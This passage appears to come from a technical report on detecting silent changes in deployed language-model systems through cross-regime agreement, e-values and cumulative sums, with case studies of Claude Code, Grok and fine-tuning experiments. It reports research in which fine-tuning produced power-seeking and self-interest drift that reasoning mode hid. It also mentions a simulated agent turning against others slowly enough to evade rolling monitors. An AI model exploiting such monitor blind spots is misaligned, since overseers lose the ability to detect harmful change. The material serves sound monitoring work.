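The run lengths for the chart and the sum assume that the retailer knows the standard deviation and that daily rates follow a normal distribution. E-values require neither assumption. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the claim.

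The retailer can multiply the daily e-values together and raise an alarm if the product reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 if nothing has changed. The retailer can therefore check every day, and stop or continue as it likes, with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5 per cent.

To bet on a fall from 85 to 83 per cent, the retailer divides the probability of each result at the lower rate by its probability at the higher rate. A mismatch multiplies the stake by 0.17/0.15, or 1.133, and a match multiplies it by 0.83/0.85, or 0.976. The day's e-value is the product of these ratios over all 400 questions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses the same kind of ratio to tell successful runs of a model from failed ones while they are still in progress.

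The method still works even though the regimes agree more often on some questions than on others, because the expected multipliers average 1 over the whole set, and the product of positive numbers that average 1 is at most 1. It does need the questions to vary independently, so a day on unusual hardware can still cause a false alarm.

The next table uses the same seven days. Its last row shows a variant that restarts the bet at 1 whenever the stake has fallen below 1.

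| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches in 400 | 58 | 66 | 70 | 67 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Day's e-value | 0.41 | 1.36 | 2.47 | 1.58 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 2.47 |
| Running product | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 2.19 | 7.29 | 13.4 | 33.0 |
| Product with restarts | 0.41 | 1.36 | 3.36 | 5.31 | 17.6 | 32.3 | 79.9 |

The running product passes 20 on day 7. The alarm would have taken much longer if the fall had come later, because each day at exactly 85 per cent multiplies the product by only 0.56. After 30 such days the product is close to zero, and it would take another 34 days at 83 per cent to reach 20.

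The variant with restarts, one of the e-detectors that Shin and colleagues developed, avoids this, but its threshold has a different meaning. A threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 days apart on average, so the retailer needs a threshold of 365 to average at most one a year. The stake in the table would reach that on about day 10, four days after the cumulative sum raised its alarm. In exchange for the delay, the retailer gets a guarantee that holds without a known standard deviation.

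Shin and colleagues tested their approach on the score differences from eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points, and they set the threshold so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. The method detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

E-values may detect changes faster than cumulative sums on real model scores. Li compared e-values with Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum, whose threshold Li set using 60 simulated runs without a change. Both kept false alarms below 10 per cent. When Li replaced the judge with the newer, more lenient model, e-values detected the change in 97 per cent of runs on assistant replies and 83 per cent on summaries, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 8 and 40 per cent. Li developed the e-value monitor and compared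 the methods on judge scores, so the result does not settle which is better for agreement rates. The cumulative sum is easier to explain to colleagues and is a reasonable first choice if the baseline days look roughly normal.

All these methods depend on the baseline average. After 14 days with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that average has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Li allows for such errors by counting a score as a decline only if it is more than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) below the measured average. For the retailer, the same margin would be five points, so the fall from 85 to 80 per cent would not count. A longer baseline and a margin of one point would suit the retailer better.

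### Rises and single topics

The retailer should also watch for rises in agreement. A monitor that looks only for falls would have missed the rise between "deployed" and "reworded" after the manager's instruction to refer every request. Li's main monitor looks only for falls in quality, so the more lenient judge could never have triggered it. Li therefore tests for shifts in both directions on the human-labelled items. With e-values, the retailer can run one bet on a fall and one on a rise, and double the threshold for each to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm.

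An overall rate can also hide a fault in one topic. Suppose the 400 questions cover eight topics with 50 questions each, and a fault lowers agreement on lost parcels from 85 to 65 per cent. The overall rate falls 2.5 points to 82.5 per cent, which is within the control limits. But the topic's own rate has fallen by more than five standard deviations, because the standard deviation for 50 questions with the same mix of stable and uncertain answers is 3.9 points.

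Li found the same with a simulated decline in one quality score on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the judge scored 30 per cent of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of scores.

Tracking the rates separately means more tests and therefore more false alarms. With eight topics and three pairs of regimes, the retailer has 24 charts. If each chart's limits are set at three standard deviations, there will be a false alarm on about 6 per cent of days, or roughly once every two weeks. Widening the limits to 3.9 standard deviations brings the rate back to about one a year. The limits for a single topic are then 15 points either side of the baseline, so the fall in the lost-parcels rate would still usually trigger an alarm on the first day.

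For e-values, the correction is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests. Li monitored five scores on six topics with a total false-alarm risk of 10 per cent, so each product of e-values had to reach 5 × 6 / 0.1 = 300. The retailer can keep its correction small by monitoring only topics where a wrong decision is expensive.

### What to do after an alarm

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed models much as factories monitor production, and lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or suspending a feature. The retailer should choose among these in advance, because the right threshold depends on the response. One alarm a month may be acceptable if an employee only has to spend an hour reading mismatches, but one a year may be too many if it stops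 all automatic refunds.

A sensible first response is to rerun the whole set the same day. If the second rate is normal, the first low rate was probably due to chance or a brief fault at the provider. If the second is also low, an employee should check for a rise in unreadable replies, read a sample of the new mismatches, and see which pairs of regimes have changed in how often they agree. Until the cause is clear, the retailer can send the affected types of request to a person.

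Requiring two alarms before acting reduces false alarms but delays detection. If agreement falls to 80 per cent, a single run crosses the three-standard-deviation limit about 70 per cent of the time, but two runs in a row both cross it only about half the time. The retailer could instead use a looser limit of two standard deviations to trigger a second run, then apply the stricter limit to the average of the two runs.

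### Slow drift and resetting the baseline

Some operators compare each day with a rolling baseline, such as the previous 14 days, so that they never have to reset it by hand, but this hides slow changes. If agreement falls by 0.1 points a day, the average of the previous 14 days stays only 0.75 points, or about half a standard deviation, above today's expected rate. The rate could fall by 18 points in six months without looking unusual on any single day. With a fixed baseline, the cumulative sum would reach its threshold after about 19 days, when the rate had fallen by about 2 points.

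A fixed baseline, by contrast, keeps raising alarms after a legitimate change. In simulations with AI agents that learn from each other, Helm and colleagues found that fixed limits flagged ordinary learning, while rolling limits missed an agent that turned against the others slowly enough. They suspect that no monitor can avoid this trade-off. The retailer's assistant isn't meant to learn between updates, so a fixed baseline suits it better.

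The retailer should therefore reset the baseline only after someone has investigated a change and accepted it. Leshin and colleagues' monitor instead resets the baseline automatically after every alarm, using the latest measurement. This produces a useful log of changes, but it would also make a harmful change part of the new baseline.

After an accepted update, the retailer repeats the baseline week, recalculates the average and standard deviation, and restarts every cumulative sum and e-value. It should never average old and new days, because the result describes neither version of the system. There is a gap in monitoring during the new baseline week because the retailer does not yet have proper limits. If the provider offers the new snapshot before retiring the old one, the retailer can avoid this gap by measuring the new baseline while the old version is still serving customers.

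Adding or retiring questions also requires resetting the baseline, because the average can change even when the model hasn't. Running the old and new question sets side by side for a week shows how much of the difference comes from the questions.

The retailer should also keep the original baseline and compare each new one with it, because small declines can add up. Five accepted updates that each lower agreement by one percentage point would take it from 85 to 80 per cent, a fall that would have raised an alarm if it had happened in a single update.

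## What recorded changes did to answers under different regimes

The best evidence that a change can affect one regime much more than another comes from an experiment in which a researcher changed two small models. Several changes to commercial products provide further evidence. Most published figures are averages for each regime, so the agreement rate usually has to be inferred.

### A change that reasoning hid

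*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, measures changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The main test model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering or, with one setting changed, answer directly. These two modes are prompting regimes that share the same weights.

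The most informative questions, on self-interest, tested whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require. There were 30 of these questions, each in six wordings, and a second model labelled every reply as aligned or not. Other sets covered clearly harmful requests and acceptance of human oversight.

Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed, by having each of 40 combinations of model and settings answer the self-interest questions twice. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, about what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the tested models, and only 2 to 16 per cent came from the labelling model. With reasoning on, the 30 questions were enough to detect a shift of about 3 points.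 Qwen's answers varied more with reasoning off, and the smallest detectable shift was then 6.5 to 8 points.

Kaplan then changed Qwen by a known amount by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 6,000 medical questions with answers. A fixed share of the answers was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. The reference was a version fine-tuned on correct answers only, so that the comparison would show the effect of the harmful content and not of the extra training.

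| Harmful share of training answers | Aligned, reasoning on | Aligned, reasoning off | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 8.8 |
| 25% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 72.8% | 22.9 |
| 75% | 95.4% | 57.4% | 38.0 |
| 90% | 87.9% | 51.7% | 36.2 |
| 100% | 84.5% | 44.8% | 39.7 |

(The middle four rows subtract the reported drift from the rates in the first row.)

With reasoning on, the model looked unaffected until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the same weights produced aligned answers 15 percentage points less often at a share of 50 per cent and 30 points less often at 75 per cent. The result was similar on new medical questions, where the model at a share of 75 per cent gave harmful answers to 2 per cent with reasoning on and 42 per cent with reasoning off.

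Internal measurements also show that the model had learned the change. At 75 per cent, a measure of power-seeking had moved 71 per cent as far as it did in the fully harmful version. The measure is sensitive but not specific, because training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

These averages limit how often the two regimes could have agreed if a monitor had compared the labels, aligned or not, with reasoning on and off. For the first version, with aligned rates of 96.6 and 87.8 per cent, agreement would be between 84.4 and 91.2 per cent, depending on how many of the misaligned answers fall on the same questions. For the version trained on 75 per cent harmful answers, with rates of 95.4 and 57.4 per cent, agreement would be at most 62 per cent. Agreement must therefore have fallen by at least 22 points between the two versions. The readings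 come partly from different servers, which could shift them by up to about 3 points, far too little to account for the fall.

The pattern the method depends on does occur, and it can be large. Comparing the reasoning-off answers alone with their earlier values would have shown much the same drop. The second regime was valuable here because a monitor that ran only the usual setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

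The last rows of the table look more like a shared change. Between 75 and 100 per cent, the aligned rate fell by about 11 points with reasoning on and 13 points with it off, so the gap between them hardly changed. Agreement on individual answers could still have fallen, because the newly misaligned answers may not be to the same questions in both regimes.

### Why reasoning hid it, and what else moved

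In a separate run at a harmful share of 75 per cent, self-interest drifted by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, although most of the runs with reasoning hit the limit before the model finished. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, which reduced the drift from about 23 to 15 points, though the effect of filler is less certain.

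Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore behaviour from the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning pushes every version towards 100 per cent aligned, which leaves little room for differences, but this cannot explain a drift of 30 points.

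The first explanation matters most for monitoring. A provider that updates a reasoning model will probably train it on examples that include reasoning. If the gap opened only because the medical examples contained no reasoning, such an update might change answers under both regimes together, and agreement would be a much weaker signal of change. The experiment cannot settle this because it covers only two open models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and no provider updates. The evidence for the jump at 90 per cent is also limited to one training run each at 90, 95 and 99 per cent, although the results are consistent.

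Harmless-looking training also affected the two regimes differently. With reasoning off, the version trained only on correct medical advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's. With reasoning on, the rate was 9 points lower, which was within the noise. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning for a specialised task can open a gap between regimes, but Kaplan had not planned the comparison, so it needs repeating.

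The number of unfinished answers also rose. The original model almost never used up its limit of 8,000 tokens before answering. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 per cent of the questions, and the fully harmful version on 40 per cent. This count needs no labels or judge, but it mostly shows that someone has trained the model further and is of little use for telling whether the training was harmful.

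A single overall score would have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested the fully harmful version on 47 questions covering seven tendencies. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. On the later questions, the self-interest score fell by about 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because Kaplan had picked self-interest for its large effect in the preliminary run. The pooled agreement rate in the lost-parcels example had the same weakness as the overall aligned rate.

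### Claude Code in spring 2026

The changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, are closer to what an operator would face. Anthropic traced complaints about it to three separate changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. The changes did not affect the API, so an outsider could have used Claude Code as one regime and the API as the other, as long as the API requests did not go through the Agent SDK.

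The right-hand column of the table is inference, since nobody has published such a comparison.

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected | Likely effect on agreement with the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Those using the default | Some fall, if the API requests fixed the effort at "high" |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those resumed after more than an hour | A fall on resumed sessions only |
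| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | All | A small fall in matching results, a large one in matching length |

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change, so it was not silent for users who read the message. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A monitor would have detected the change only on tasks where the extra thinking affects the result. If the API regime also used medium effort, the effort setting would have affected agreement from 4 March on only by closing any gap that had existed before.

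The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

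An ordinary probe set would also have missed this bug, because each question opens a new session and no session is ever idle for an hour. To catch it, the monitor would have needed one regime that starts a task, waits an hour, and then continues over several turns, and an API regime that receives the same history with the reasoning intact. Few operators would think to test this before hearing about the bug.

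The third change limited the model, through the system prompt, to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of this size is hard to detect from an agreement rate. Suppose it lowered agreement with the API by 3 points, with 5 per cent of tasks changing from matching to not matching and 2 per cent changing the other way. By the formula from the previous section, detecting it with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm risk and 80 per cent power would take about 600 tasks, run both before and after the change. Running that many coding tasks in the four days before Anthropic withdrew the limits would have been expensive.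 Average reply length would probably have revealed the change within a few dozen tasks.

The limits also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so there was no earlier record of how that model behaved in Claude Code without them. Only users who stayed on an older model had a baseline.

Even so, the comparison might have helped locate the fault. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, partly because each change affected different users at different times. A fall in agreement while API answers stayed steady would have suggested to outsiders that the fault was in the product. It would not have shown which part of the product had changed, and the first two changes were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April.

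One user found evidence of a change without comparing prompting regimes. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account describes closely matching symptoms but does not confirm everything in her report. Her analysis required no reference answers, and it used records of how the model worked, which a monitor that reads only final answers would discard.

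### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The clearest case of a prompt edit that changed one product is xAI's chatbot Grok, which spent several hours in May 2025 bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had explained an incident in February in the same way.

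The statement refers only to the bot on X. If the API did not use that prompt, its answers should have stayed the same, and agreement between the two routes should have fallen sharply on almost any question that triggered the new instruction. In one affected conversation, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics, so even a probe set with no political questions might have detected the change. This is an inference, because no matched API answers from those hours are available.

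The schedule would have been the greater difficulty. A weekly check would very probably have missed an edit that lasted a few hours, and a daily check would have caught it only if run during those hours. Users noticed the edit sooner because the answers were so strange.

Afterwards, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, IT-Online reported. Outsiders can compare each published version with the last, but they cannot confirm that it is the one in use, so an unexplained fall in agreement could still be evidence of an undisclosed change.

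### Changes under a fixed model name

The Claude Code and Grok changes happened in the software around the model. Researchers have also found changes in behaviour while the model name in their requests stayed the same. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models, varying the verb, the order of the options and the labels. With thinking off, a measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's pull towards the first option changed by −0.091 over seven weeks, in requests sent by the same route with the same model identifier.

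The measured change was smaller when the route changed as well. Huang reports an overall shift of −0.057 and splits it into −0.091 for time and +0.034 for everything else, including the text that a command-line program adds to each request. The second figure could easily be zero, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.028 to +0.153. Anyone who compared an old batch from one route with a new batch from the other would have seen only part of the change over time.

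Attribution to the provider is limited for the same reason. The comparison by one route shows that something changed while the identifier did not, but not whether the change was to the weights, the serving software or a default. The remaining +0.034 combines the effect of the command-line program with any effect of the few days between the two batches, and Huang treats it as a rough limit on the program's effect, not a measurement.

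The amount of thinking was the least stable part of Sonnet 4.6 in these data. Claude models can vary how much they think within the setting a user requests. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no thinking on 96.5 per cent of requests. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used 7 tokens, and at maximum effort it typically used 656. Two regimes called "reasoning off" and "reasoning on" may therefore be almost the same, and an unannounced change in how readily the model thinks could make them more or less alike. An operator who uses this pair should record how many reasoning tokens each answer used.

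Drift can distort a comparison between regimes, as Huang's comparison of settings shows. The answers at maximum effort came about two weeks after those at the other three settings, and the drift occurred over that interval. The differences between maximum effort and the rest therefore reflect both the setting and the passage of time. Running all regimes on the same day, in mixed order, avoids this problem.

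In the same study, Huang sent identical prompts again after days or weeks, and the answers matched 97.5 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001, although one answer in seven had changed. Most of those changes probably came from random sampling.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sharper change in GPT-4o. Its experiment used the same snapshot, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", for eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. The main measure, the strength of a coupling between preferences, averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation.

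That conclusion is too strong. The statistics show convincingly that the two batches differ, but they don't show why. The researchers checked that the protocol and the endpoint were the same, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce an exact zero in every run, for example if the software stopped reading the replies correctly. A second regime processed by separate code would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

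Changes are easier to explain when a model's name is an alias. Kaplan cites an audit by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Because the tests used long conversations, they don't show whether short questions would have revealed the change.

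### The missing direct test

None of this evidence measures how well cross-regime agreement works as an alarm. A direct test would edit a prompt or tool in known ways in some copies of the system, leave other copies unchanged, and count how often the agreement rate raised an alarm in each group. The unchanged copies are essential because the alarm is useless if it goes off just as often without an edit. A limited search of preprints found no such test.

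Related proposals mostly compare versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends measuring the share of requests whose outcome, such as an answer or a handoff to a person, differs between two consecutive versions of a system. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests signals such as the change in the probability a model assigns to an answer, and finds that none works for every update. Both start from a known update, but an operator facing a silent change does not know when or whether it happened.

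Kaplan's experiment comes closest to testing this signal, because it includes known changes, unchanged repeats and two regimes on the same weights. It reports an aligned rate for each regime but not how often their answers match. The labels for individual replies are public, so another researcher could calculate agreement between reasoning on and reasoning off at each harmful share without rerunning the models. That would test the signal on changes to the weights, but testing it on edits to prompts and tools would need a separate experiment.

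## Whether lower agreement means worse answers

A lasting fall in agreement between "deployed" and "bare" shows that answers have changed, but not whether customers are getting worse decisions. Most research on agreement is about the narrower question of whether a model is more likely to be wrong on questions where its answers differ. It often is, so disagreement can help identify which requests to check. But the overall agreement rate can fall even as answers improve, as it did when the engineer repaired the lookup tool for some regimes and forgot "bare".

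### Agreement as a guide to single answers

The largest audit of this kind is by Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano, 50 times each at temperature 1. This produced 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, which have four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. (A share of 0.8 corresponds to a repeat agreement of about two thirds, because repeat agreement counts matching pairs.)

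Agreement was weakly correlated with correctness in every comparison. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) to 0.59 (GPT-4.1 mini on AIME). The next table splits the GPQA results at an agreement of 0.8. Its last column is approximate because it is calculated from Ding's rounded averages.

| Model on GPQA | Share of results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong when it was lower |
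|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% | 65% |

With high agreement, the error rate fell by roughly half for GPT-4.1 mini but by only about a quarter for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. Even when GPT-4.1 repeated its answer, it was wrong almost half the time. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. A few of these errors may come from faulty questions, since Ding found some that seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key.

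These models are now old, and the participants did not record which snapshots they used. Ding repeated part of the test in May 2026 with fixed snapshots and 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48 per cent of questions. A small check on newer models, with ten answers per question, gave mixed results. When agreement was high, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 per cent of the time and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20 per cent of the time.

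These figures all describe repeated runs of one regime, but Ding's test of answer order gives some idea of what a second regime adds. The two larger OpenAI models answered 48 questions 50 times in each of three option orders, the original and two shuffled ones. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56 per cent of questions with GPT-4.1 and 35 per cent with mini. A model can therefore answer consistently in one order but differently in another, so comparing regimes exposes some errors that repeated runs miss.

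*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), a study at the investment company Vanguard, tested newer models on deliberately altered questions. The questions came from professional finance exams and a set of calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each one in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original and altered questions, and each set of answers received a consistency score from 0 to 1. The 23,170 results divide as follows, with the error rates calculated from the counts.

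| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Low consistency was a useful warning, because the odds of an error were about eight times higher in the low-consistency group. Yet 60 per cent of all errors were in the high-consistency group, because that group contains 90 per cent of the results. If consistency had carried no information, the high-consistency group would have contained about 90 per cent of the errors. A company that accepted only consistent answers would cut its error rate by a third but still accept most of the errors.

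More sampling would not remove many of those mistakes. In 77.7 per cent of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all the altered versions. The share was 100 per cent when the options were reordered or relabelled, and 68.5 per cent for paraphrases. The two models also made 159 of these consistent errors on the same items. Zhang and colleagues would have expected about 45 if the models failed independently. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since hard questions make all models fail more often, but the overlap does mean that asking the other model would have missed many of these errors.

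Zhang and colleagues also argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the share of consistent but wrong results only from 7.2 to 5.05 per cent. The drop is small largely because of their default scoring formula. Under it, four answers score 0.59 when one differs from the other three, so any threshold above 0.59 already requires all four to match, which left almost nothing more for a stricter threshold to exclude.

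Whether high agreement can guarantee a correct answer depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across the possible wrong answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work this out for models that read charts in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, and the same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose a request should be approved, and the assistant is equally likely to deny or refer it when it makes a mistake. Neither wrong answer can then appear in more than half of the runs, so any answer that does must be right. But if every mistake is a denial, the assistant could deny the request every time, so no level of agreement would guarantee a correct answer.

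The chart-reading models were closer to the second case. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the remaining mistakes were concentrated enough that agreement would typically have had to exceed 67 to 75 per cent to guarantee a correct answer. Measuring this concentration requires an answer key. Khanbayov and Kurban had one because a program drew their charts from known data. The retailer would need labelled requests, and the figure could change with the next update.

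### From single answers to a change in the rate

The Vanguard figures illustrate what an operator assumes when it reads falling agreement as falling accuracy. Suppose 10 per cent of all answers move from the consistent group to the inconsistent one, and their error rates stay at 5.8 and 33.7 per cent respectively. The overall error rate would then rise by 2.8 percentage points, which is 10 per cent of the difference between the two rates. Even on these assumptions, which favour the operator's reading, a large fall in consistency implies a fairly small loss of accuracy.

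Either error rate can change when the system changes. For example, the misread return window added errors on requests where the regimes agreed. The eightfold difference in odds comes from two models that were not changed between measurements, so it gives no information about the error rates after an update.

Ding's averages allow a rough comparison of changes in agreement with changes in answer quality. Each row below compares two of the tested set-ups as if a provider had replaced one with the other.

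| Replacement | Questions | Agreement between repeats | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano by mini | GPQA | 0.76 → 0.83 | 40% → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 nano by mini | AIME | 0.39 → 0.51 | 23% → 32% |
| Direct answers by step-by-step reasoning, mini | GPQA | 0.80 → 0.79 | 52% → 58% |
| Direct answers by step-by-step reasoning, mini | AIME | 0.58 → 0.61 | 36% → 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini by GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.82 → 0.89 | 52% → 48% |
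| GPT-4.1 mini by GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 → 0.46 | 24% → 17% |

Agreement and accuracy rose together in three of the six cases. In the other three, accuracy moved by 4 to 7 points while agreement stayed level or moved the other way. The table is only suggestive, because some of the differences are within sampling error (mini and GPT-4.1 had equal accuracy on GPQA in the later rerun) and the agreement is between repeats of one regime. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that apply a concept more consistently also tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. A provider that switched to a more consistent model could therefore raise the retailer's agreement rate without improving its decisions.

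### Which answers an update breaks

An update can improve a model on average and still break many answers that were right before. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* counts these broken answers for six updates to open models, five between comparable versions and one from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got wrong 365 (29 per cent) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update broke only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

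The study tested whether measurements of the two models could predict which answers would break. For multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, the best predictor was usually the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text more often helped. Combining several measurements rarely improved on the best single one.

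Most of the predictions got worse without reference answers. The table gives the range of AUCs over the five comparable updates on MMLU-Pro, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating broken answers from the rest.

| Measurement on MMLU-Pro | AUC among answers known to have been right | AUC among all answers |
|---|---|---|
| New model's confidence | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Difference between old and new probabilities for the options | 0.94–1.00 | 0.67–0.77 |

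The second row illustrates the retailer's problem. If the old answer was right, switching to another option is always a mistake, so measuring the switch identifies the broken answers almost perfectly. But an operator who doesn't know whether the old answer was right can't tell whether the switch broke a correct answer, corrected a wrong one or replaced one mistake with another.

Removing the labels lowered some scores less on programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the comparison of probabilities scored 0.80 with labels and 0.76 without for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. For the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, it scored 0.64 with labels and 0.52 without, which is barely better than guessing.

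The study also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. In three selected cases, this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The benefit was limited because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly.

The retailer could not copy this approach because it requires access to the models' weights and internal probabilities, and usually to the old version too. The study also did not test agreement between prompts, and it leaves changes to system prompts and scaffolds to future work. Its results therefore cannot show how well a fall in agreement would predict broken answers.

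### Training that raises agreement

A provider may train a model to give the same answer to differently worded prompts, which raises the agreement rate whether or not the answers improve. Hejabi and colleagues developed a method, Flip-Flop Consistency, that trains for this agreement without reference answers. The model answers each question under several prompt templates. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, training treats that answer as correct and makes it more likely under every template. Training also moves the probabilities under the less confident templates towards those under the most confident ones.

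On average over eleven datasets, this raised the agreement of the small model Qwen2.5-3B by 11.62 percentage points and its F1 by 8.94. F1 measures accuracy by combining false positives and missed cases. With Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. The study addresses whether agreement and F1 move together more directly than the other evidence does, because it measures agreement between prompts and reports both figures before and after a known change.

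| Model and dataset | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HellaSwag (choosing the end of a story) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| Llama, WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52.3 → 88.8 | 44.7 → 54.6 |
| Qwen, WiC (comparing meanings of a word) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama, WiC | 59.5 → 65.1 | 35.4 → 29.8 |

Across all eleven datasets, the change in agreement correlates with the change in F1 at 0.86 for Qwen but only 0.18 for Llama (calculated from the published scores). An operator who used Qwen's results to predict how accuracy would change with a rise in agreement would have been badly wrong about Llama. The level of agreement can also be a poor guide to accuracy. On WiC, Qwen's templates agreed 85 per cent of the time before training, but its F1 was 11.5.

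Agreement rose in 21 of the 22 cases, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it falls. Swarm distillation, the comparison method in the same study, lowered Qwen's agreement on seven datasets. The two largest falls, of about 6 points each, were on WSC and on CB, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. F1 rose on both, by 3.7 and 2.6 points. Both datasets are small, and chance may explain the gains, but these results show no sign that the largest falls in agreement did the most harm.

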